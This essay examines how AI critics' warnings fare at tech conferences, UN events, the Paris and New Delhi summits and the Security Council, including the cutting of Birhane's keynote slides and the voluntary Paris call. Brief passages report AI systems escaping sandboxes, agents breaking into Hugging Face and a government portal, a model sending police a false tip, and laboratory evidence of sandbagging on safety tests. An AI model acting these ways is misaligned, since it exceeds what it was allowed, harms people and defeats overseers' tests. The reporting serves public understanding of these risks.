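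Marcus's claim is easier to check, because readers can look up which countries, jobs and years the study covers. They also need to know how large an effect it could have missed, since "no significant impact" means the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. BetaKit describes the study as a test of whether AI affected the workplaces' bottom line, but pay and hours are poor evidence about profits. No study available in May 2025 could settle how AI would affect work by late 2026.

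Web Summit invited Marcus back the next year. BetaKit's *Web Summit Vancouver opens with tech's biggest question* reports that its founder, Paddy Cosgrave, told the opening-night crowd in 2026 that he hoped they would "disagree fiercely" with some of the speakers. Cosgrave presented the main disagreement as whether closed American models or free Chinese ones would win. Marcus doesn't fit on either side because he thinks both kinds are the wrong technology.

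In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, Marcus (2026) describes his keynote as an interview about the risks of spending enormous sums on data centres. The following month, Fortune (2026) reported his reasons, which were that chips lose value when better ones come out and that cheaper models may not need so many of them.

The morning after the keynote, co-host Casey Lau mentioned Marcus among the speakers who had addressed serious problems and expressed confidence that the start-ups and investors in Vancouver would solve them, according to Web Summit's summary, *Opening remarks* (2026). AI generated the summary from a transcript that was also AI-generated, and Web Summit advises readers to verify it. If it is accurate, Lau turned a warning about reckless investment into encouragement for investors. Marcus might partly agree with Lau, since he wants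 more money to go to alternatives to language models.

At the Ai4 conference, Hinton appeared on a panel called "A Historic Convergence" with Li and Ng, who both disagreed with him. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton called recent escapes from sandboxes "scary". Li, whose image collection helped start the deep-learning boom, asked for "science, not science fiction". Ng accused leading laboratories of spreading fear to get laws against models that anyone can download.

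Ng's accusation is a reason to be suspicious of the laboratories, but it doesn't rebut Hinton, who was suspicious of them too. Hinton compared the industry's attitude to regulation with that of tobacco companies, and said that regulation was AI's steering wheel, not its brakes. The organiser chose whom to invite to the panel, so its balance of views can't show how researchers in general are divided.

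Buntz checked some of the speakers' claims about jobs. Hinton said that paralegal work was "more or less disappearing", but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicts that paralegal employment will stay flat through 2034. Ng cited a survey by a chief executive he didn't name, in which AI had replaced only 1.4% of people who had lost their jobs. Gallup got a similar result in early 2026, when 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the reason. But workers may not know why they lost their jobs, and neither figure includes people companies decided not to hire.

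### Mockery

The mockery of Marcus is easiest to document online. After he wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, Altman posted about a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either, and Musk was still sharing a meme about it in June 2024, according to Fortune. None of the jokes addressed whether larger models were bringing smaller gains. LeCun has since become a critic of language models himself.

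The teasing at Bug Bash was gentler and included arguments. Wilson asked Marcus why the underlying technique mattered if language models were already so useful. Marcus replied that it matters to anyone who cares about science. One attendee, muratbuffalo (2026), wrote in *BugBash'26* that he thought Marcus was trying to rename progress in AI as neurosymbolic AI. He compared this to the programmer Richard Stallman's campaign over the name of the Linux operating system.

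The next speaker, Frank McSherry of the database company Materialize, said he and his company got 10 to 100 times the benefit from AI. muratbuffalo adds "sorry Gary", which could be McSherry's joke or the blogger's. The post doesn't explain what McSherry measured, so his figure is as hard to check as Palma's claim.

Marcus told the audience that current AI couldn't watch a film it hadn't been trained on, such as *One Battle After Another*, and understand Sean Penn's character. muratbuffalo thought this underestimated the models and suggested testing the claim. A test would take little effort, but the model would have to be one that hadn't read reviews of the film, and the testers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as understanding the character.

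Reports differ on what Marcus predicted. The blogger wrote that Marcus said there would be no artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) until 2027 or 2028. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he thinks the necessary breakthroughs will take at least a decade. The blogger may have mistaken a prediction that such a system won't exist by 2027 or 2028 for a prediction that it will arrive then.

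Marcus told AFP in Vancouver in 2025 that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had once offered to bet him any amount that hallucinations would disappear within three months. Marcus proposed $100,000, and Hoffman declined, according to The Star. This is only Marcus's version of the conversation. A bet with a sum and a deadline requires both sides to be specific about what they predict.

### Executives who partly agree

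At the Axios summit, Marcus said that language models hallucinate even when users tell them not to, and called the models "a dress rehearsal" for more general AI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. Levie, who runs the software company Box, was more optimistic but agreed that "the technology has limitations" and needs human oversight. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI and co-founded Sierra, said that dismissing AI as snake oil would be a mistake but that there "probably is a bubble", Axios reported.

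Such concessions do a seller little harm. Levie can still sell AI to companies whose employees check its work. Taylor expects a handful of "truly generational" companies to survive a bubble, much as Amazon and Google survived the dot-com crash. At least in the remarks Axios published, neither man told customers which tasks his products fail at.

Hassabis was more specific at the same summit. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis advierte sobre la IA* (2025) reports that he acknowledged agents couldn't yet complete complex tasks fully reliably and predicted they would be much closer within a year. Most of that year has now passed. The growth in METR's 80% time horizons supports his prediction, but the Princeton study's small gains in consistency support it much less, and "much closer" is too vague to settle which measure should count.

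In Dublin the following October, Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots". By then Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a homicide, according to Daily Sabah's *AI hacks 'early warning shots' if systems not secure, Hassabis says* (2026).

Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* probably misquotes his speech in its headline, which includes the words "AI systems are not healthy yet". Daily Sabah and The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) quote him as saying that the systems "aren't that powerful yet", apparently at the same point in the speech. Infobae has the same quote in Spanish.

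The wording matters because if Hassabis said "not healthy", he was admitting that today's products are defective. "Not that powerful" would explain why the incidents did little damage, and it fits his next sentence, that there could be major ones in the next year or two. If he said "not that powerful", which is more likely, he agreed with the people who warn about future systems but conceded much less about present ones.

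He did ask for measures that would affect Google, including an international standards body, certification in proportion to the risks, and help from experts in containing dangerous biological and nuclear materials. He also suggested that defenders might use the most capable systems to fix security flaws before those systems are generally released, which could delay sales to everyone else. Smith, Microsoft's president, went further and said the industry needed to get over its "allergy" to regulation.

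But both men want rules that leave room for innovation, and neither proposal can be enforced until somebody writes the test a model must pass. Hassabis told the summit that even researchers don't agree on what the risks are or how big they are, so writing that test will be difficult.

At the same event, O'Mara, from the payments company Stripe, called AI "a complete replatform of the economy". She said AI companies were expanding abroad faster than any earlier generation of online software companies. Stripe could support that claim by publishing its customers' sales by country and year, though fast sales would show that people want the products, not that the products are safe.

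### The warning as a sales argument

In TechRadar's *AI conversations at Davos have sprinted ahead* (2026), an engineering executive at UnlikelyAI described businesses and journalists at the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos asking anxious questions about AI's security, its returns and whether it was a bubble. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned there that AI would avoid becoming a bubble only if its benefits spread widely. The UnlikelyAI executive thought even this warning missed the main problem, that language models hallucinate because of how they work.

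The article recommends neurosymbolic AI, which Marcus also favours. Its author writes that "reliable AI isn't something we're waiting to invent" because such systems already exist. The author's employer, UnlikelyAI, sells them. TechRadar names the employer and marks the piece as an outside contribution, but the article doesn't mention that the company would profit from its advice.

The diagnosis is partly right, but the article makes the problem sound more hopeless than the mathematics implies, since Kalai and colleagues showed that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. The remedy also has the usual weakness of a hybrid system. If the neural network misinterprets "not covered" in an insurance policy as "covered", the rules will reliably approve the wrong claim.

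The article names no customers and gives no error rates or test results. A manager who finds it persuasive could ask UnlikelyAI to run its system on a few hundred of the manager's own documents, using questions whose answers people have already checked. The manager would need to count both the wrong answers and the questions the system refused to answer. Raji and colleagues want this kind of proof from every seller of AI, including those who agree with AI's critics.

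Marcus is less confident than UnlikelyAI about how much is ready. According to muratbuffalo, he said at Bug Bash that general intelligence would need another five to ten breakthroughs. The two claims don't strictly conflict, since UnlikelyAI is describing business decisions with clear rules and Marcus was talking about machines that can understand a new film or novel. But a buyer could easily take his criticism of language models as an endorsement of any product described as "neurosymbolic".

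Antithesis has a similar interest in the warnings. The slogan for Bug Bash was "A conference on extracting reliable software from the slop factory", and a company that finds bugs benefits from worry about AI-written code. But it also gave keynotes to engineers from OpenAI and Google (Antithesis, 2026), and its chief executive challenged Marcus instead of just agreeing with him. The company's interest is a reason to check its claims about its own tool, but not to ignore what speakers said at its conference.

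### What audiences thought

There is no good evidence of what audiences thought of these talks, and none of what they did afterwards. Reporters recorded full rooms and, in Vancouver in 2025, laughter at a remark by Marcus that seemed to be about President Trump. The description of Hinton's panel as "standing-room-only" comes from the organiser, Ai4. Web Summit counted 20,235 attendees in 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many heard Marcus or believed him. A full room doesn't show that the audience agreed, since people also go to hear famous speakers they disagree with.

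Audience members rarely publish detailed reactions, but the blogger at Bug Bash did. He was sceptical of Marcus's predictions but still thought that being able to "jailbreak" a future general AI would be bad news. He is a software specialist who enjoys writing about conferences, so his reaction can't be treated as representative of the thousands of managers and investors at Web Summit or Ai4.

An organiser could study the effect of these warnings at little expense. Web Summit, for example, could use the app that attendees already use to plan their day. Before a talk, it could ask them how much they trust AI products, and six months later, whether they had tested a product before buying it. People who choose to hear Marcus may already be sceptical, so the fairest comparison would be between those who won a seat at his talk by lottery and those who entered but missed out.

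## How public-interest summits receive the warnings

Critics get prominent slots at summits that the United Nations and governments organise, and in November 2026 the leaders of the European Union listened to Hinton in person. Critics might expect a better hearing at these summits than at Web Summit and Ai4, which depend on companies that want to sell AI, because the UN and governments have wider duties. But in 2025 the organisers of a UN summit pressed Birhane to cut her keynote slides hours before she spoke. The declarations that governments signed in Paris in 2025 and 2026 are voluntary.

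### Birhane's slides

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs the AI for Good summit, which began in 2017, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Frederic Werner, one of its founders, told GZERO that the summit's mission was to find practical uses of AI for global problems and partners to carry them out. Birhane called her 2025 keynote "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism", so the organisers had reason to expect criticism. Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can solve most social problems.

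The organisers also had time to object earlier. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she submitted her abstract more than a month before the summit and her slides a week before. On the morning of 8 July, two hours before the talk, the organisers told her the talk needed substantial changes.

She gave more detail in an interview with Goudarzi (2025), *AI for good, with caveats*. An email had asked her to come early and rehearse. The organisers praised her work at length, then told her to change the slides or replace the keynote with a "fireside chat", an informal conversation on stage. She had declined such chats in earlier years and had accepted this time only because she was invited to give a keynote.

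They spent about an hour going through the slides. Birhane removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and took out a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide calling for "No AI for War Crimes" that showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers said she could add hundreds of other logos so that it wouldn't single out those five. They then told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later. Another speaker had casually suggested talking to *The New York Times*, and Birhane suspects this made the organisers think it was safer to let her speak.

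The ITU has not publicly contradicted Birhane's account. The agency told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" but did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told the outlet that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised. She has published both the original slides and the version she showed, so readers can see what changed, but not who asked for the changes or why.

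The official video is missing the first five or six minutes of the talk, and Birhane says the organisers gave no reason. This alone is weak evidence of censorship, because a technical fault could also have cut off the start of the recording.

The dispute was about war and named companies, not about whether AI works. Birhane still told the audience about Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and biased language models. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) write in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the summit censored her on topics "like AI's societal impact", but that description is too broad. The case gives little evidence of how the ITU would treat a speaker who criticised a product's error rate.

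Birhane concludes that the ITU wants to protect business. Diplomacy could explain some of the cuts, since an agency with 194 member states has reasons to avoid the words "Israel" and "genocide" on its main stage. But it doesn't explain why the organisers objected to the slide about Meta or wanted to hide five logos among hundreds, and commercial interests fit those requests better. ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) lists Microsoft among the top-tier sponsors and partners of the 2026 summit, and Google and Cisco at lower levels, so three of the five companies on the disputed slide supported the next summit. This shows that the ITU had a conflict of interest by then, but not that money decided what was cut on the morning of the keynote.

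Despite the cuts, Birhane still used the recorded part of the talk to accuse Microsoft and Google by name of working with governments that enable war crimes. She said that people had lost their jobs for pointing this out. She asked the UN to end partnerships with such companies, and said that being allowed to speak was "a good start".

The ITU does give some warnings itself. In her opening speech that year, its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, celebrated AI's progress and then cautioned about its risks and about inequality, according to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). Organisers may find a warning about AI in general easier to host than one about a sponsor or a member state. One case can't establish that preference, but it would explain why Birhane could talk about biased data without objection.

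### Who gets the main stage

Birhane also counted the 82 speakers on the summit's main stage, using the event's website. Industry supplied 37 (45%), universities five (6%) and civil society organisations three (4%). The other 37 presumably came mostly from governments and UN bodies.

The count is good evidence of whom the organisers chose, but a speaker's employer doesn't determine what they will say. Hassabis works for Google but warned in Dublin about hacking, and an academic may come to promote a new robot. Counting the minutes speakers spent on what AI can do and on how it fails would be more informative, but would take much longer. Repeating the simpler count every year would at least show whether the balance of speakers was changing.

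The 2026 AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July as part of a larger week of digital events in Geneva. *AI beckons to everyone everywhere* (ITEdgeNews, 2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, up from more than 11,000 from 169 countries in 2025 (ITU, 2025). Both figures combine AI for Good with a second ITU event, the World Summit on the Information Society forum. *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland* (Richardson, 2026) puts attendance at about 4,000, which may exclude the forum.

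Richardson describes the summit as mainly a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off their latest applications, robots and cars, with policy discussions alongside. The programme also covered subjects that critics care about, including the security of agents, deepfakes, and how to test AI systems. These sessions could help if they produced tests that buyers can use. An engineer who wants to know how to measure an agent's failures may learn more from a workshop than from a keynote about existential risk.

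According to IISD (2026), the summit's most important meeting was the first session of the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, co-chair the commission, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair, according to IT-Online's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the commission's roughly 44 members.

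The commission's three themes are trust, access and impact. Under "trust", members will look for a level of intervention that makes development responsible without restricting innovation or economic resilience, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026). This assumes that responsible development never requires giving up some innovation. Amodei and Huang, whose companies both have seats on the commission, disagree about whether it does.

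More than 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists, complained that civil society and academia were apparently missing from the commission. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), they wrote that international bodies too often invite such groups "to observe rather than participate", or ask for comments once the priorities are fixed. They asked for independent members and offered to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva that week.

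There is a case for including the executives, since Jassy, unlike a professor, can change how Amazon tests its products. But they are poorly placed to judge whether their own companies' claims are true. Independent members could do that, and adding them would require little change. Even if civil society and academia each got two new seats, the two groups together would hold fewer than one seat in ten.

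The signatories were happier with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in the same building on 6 and 7 July and open to all 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society. Consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills and infrastructure) first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first.

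This difference probably explains much of how summits treat warnings. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and a minister from a country where many people have never used a chatbot has good reason to worry about being left behind. Birhane would answer that such countries may get systems that work badly for them because the training data favour Western values. Both concerns call for testing products where people will use them, and announcements from Geneva can't replace that testing.

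Bengio played a prominent part in the dialogue as co-chair of a new UN scientific panel of 40 experts. In its first report, presented to the full meeting, the panel said that the length of software tasks agents can do was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms. Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

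### Paris and New Delhi

Governments have held a separate series of AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The first had "safety" in its name, the 2025 one in Paris had "action", and the 2026 one in New Delhi had "impact". Alanoca and Okolo see this as a move away from safety and governance towards innovation and national champions.

Critics were on the main programme of the Paris summit in February 2025. Trust in AI was one of the five official themes, and Birhane spoke on a panel about AI in the public interest. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane praises the range of participants but complains that the summit ignored the power of large companies and the military use of AI.

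In the speech that got the most attention, J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, instead warned that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped developers from taking risks, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, replied soon afterwards that AI needed rules to move forward. But he had also announced €109 billion of investment, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced plans to raise €200 billion for the EU.

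Sixty-one countries, including China and India, signed a final statement. It prioritized making AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The United States, Britain and the leading technology companies did not sign. A developer could agree with the whole list, including "safe", without changing a product. The first three summits produced only non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

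Organisers of the New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants in February 2026, compared with a little over 1,000 in Paris. According to Devex's *Special edition*, an estimated 50,000 people crowded the main venue, and long queues and traffic made some speakers miss their panels. Many people had come to look for work or funding.

The summit itself did include warnings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* describes a panel there on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. He said that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight", because an agent can work for hours or days without anyone watching. He wanted agents to be much more reliable before people trusted them with their passwords. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which supports his warning.

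Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, made a case for safety that suits a country eager to adopt AI. She said Singapore builds no aircraft but couldn't be a major air hub without strict aviation standards. She also said badly aimed rules would give citizens "a false promise". Her argument avoids the choice between safety and access that divided the groups the UN consulted, but the comparison is imperfect because aviation regulators had decades of crash investigations to learn from.

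Other critics got less prominence. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the safety report, noted that civil society organisations were excluded from the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended. According to Alanoca and Okolo, she was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

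Many of the safety researchers met at AI Safety Connect, which drew more than 250 people from government, industry and academia. The Manila Times' *"GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026) calls the event part of the summit, while Alanoca and Okolo list it among events outside the main programme. Russell also made his comparison of AI with nuclear power at an event held alongside the summit.

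At AI Safety Connect, Bengio described laboratory evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it can on a safety test and so avoids restrictions. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, feared that the public and policymakers were growing numb to warnings. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggested taking time to pause, audit systems and share information.

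Moving these speakers to a side event may not have hurt them much, even though it sounds like a demotion. Teo and Malaysia's digital minister were among the 250 people who came, and that audience may be more useful to a campaigner than a hall full of jobseekers. Everyone else loses out, because someone like a hospital manager who has come to New Delhi to choose an AI product is unlikely to attend a meeting about sandbagging.

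The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds its own meeting in Paris for such warnings. Speakers there don't have to compete with product launches for slots, and they can argue about details that would lose a general audience. But most attendees already accept that AI can be unsafe, so a warning there may improve the research without reaching any buyers.

### The Security Council

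The UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was mainly about the warnings. France called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face's Delangue addressed the council, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told council members "the dangers are real and imminent" and called for licensing of the most advanced AI. In July, he and Ressa had kept recommendations out of their panel's report. He is entitled to his own opinion on policy, but governments that oppose licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the panel's evidence as advocacy.

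Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". According to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions alone.

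The council's members disagreed on how to respond. Britain and France supported more public control, and China's ambassador asked for stronger regulation and emergency procedures. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected global regulation, arguing that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they don't yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

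Kratsios has a point about detailed rules, which can be out of date before they take effect. But his premise also supports Russell's demand that developers prove safety before release. Governments also don't need to understand why a model caused a break-in to require companies to report it.

The session was a briefing, so it committed nobody to anything. Binding action would need American consent, because the United States can veto the council's resolutions. The United States was open to some cooperation, however, and was already discussing with China a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents.

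### The Paris call of November 2026

Less than seven weeks later, several governments and companies adopted some of what Amodei had asked for. On 9 November, Macron convened them remotely to launch the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which follows the Canadian government's announcement, lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as did AI Safety Connect and LawZero, Bengio's research project.

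Reports disagree about whether Japan endorsed the declaration. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the first endorsers. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister joined the discussion but stressed that countries could take different approaches to oversight. Japan probably attended but did not sign, at least at first. Britain's prime minister also took part but was not on the list of signatories.

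The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration remains open for signature, but without the two leading AI powers it leaves out much of frontier AI development.

The published commitments address all four kinds of warning to some extent:

| Warning | What the signatories agreed |
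|---|---|
| Language models are unreliable | Disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of the most advanced models |
| Nobody can secure agents | Test for malicious use and give early warning of serious cyber incidents |
| Sellers make untested claims | Allow some independent testing, and work towards a public directory that makes risk assessments comparable |
| People may lose control | Test for loss of control and prepare ways to shut models down |

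This is much more specific than the February 2025 statement, and the directory could be particularly useful. Developers currently publish results from different tests, so a customer often can't tell whether one model resists prompt injection better than another. A standard format would let customers compare models if developers ran comparable tests.

However, the commitments cover the most advanced models, and many of the products that Raji and Birhane criticise are much simpler. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, would probably fall outside the agreement.

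The agreement is voluntary, and Macron's office announced no timetable or penalties, so each company decides how early to give warnings. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and it could take that long again unless the signatories set a deadline. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that voluntary standards had failed before. He wants regulators to follow up.

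The speeches may have had little to do with the improvement. Between the two Paris texts, agents broke into Hugging Face and a government portal, which gave leaders concrete incidents to respond to. Nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-ins, but the researchers had at least prepared proposals that governments could use.

Other summit texts also suggest that specific harms are easier to act on. In June 2026, the G7 leaders had lunch with executives from AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' declarations promised age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material. Few politicians want to oppose such measures, and a regulator can check whether a chatbot asks for a user's age more easily than whether it might escape control.

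### Hinton in Dublin

Four days after the Paris call, Hinton spoke to EU leaders at an informal summit in Dublin, where they held their first strategic discussion of AI. According to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, the agenda had two debates on AI, one on competitiveness with Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, and one on safety, security and society with Hinton. Von der Leyen said beforehand that the risks under discussion included AI escaping control.

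Hinton had just heard Christiano's lectures in Toronto. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying the Daily Mail, reports that Hinton had been telling audiences to worry about machines becoming smarter than people within ten years, while Christiano talked about the next 18 months. Hinton called this terrifying and planned to tell the leaders and see how they reacted. Their warnings are therefore not independent, and a leader who heard both shouldn't count one as confirmation of the other.

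Mensch wanted Europe to move faster. According to Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*, his company, Mistral, hadn't joined Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slowdown, which it saw as a tactic to protect America's lead. Mistral had signed the Paris call that same week, but a company can accept safety tests and still oppose slowing down. Mistral would benefit from the European investment that Mensch recommended.

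The leaders' public statements afterwards were closer to Mensch's position. Von der Leyen called for faster adoption and said that Europe's "technological sovereignty" needed at least €500 billion, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Macron wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said that Europe had to maximise AI's opportunities and control its risks. InfoCom reports that he also called clear oversight a condition for public trust.

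Nobody had expected major decisions at an informal meeting, so the lack of new safety rules is weak evidence that the leaders ignored Hinton. Mensch didn't receive any money either. Von der Leyen's €500 billion was an estimate of what Europe needs, and a financing proposal is due to follow. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and that a summit on social policy later that year will focus on its effects on society.

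Unlike the other hosts, the EU already has a binding AI law, but in the summer of 2026 it postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. Those requirements cover uses such as hiring and welfare, where Raji and Birhane have found products that don't work.
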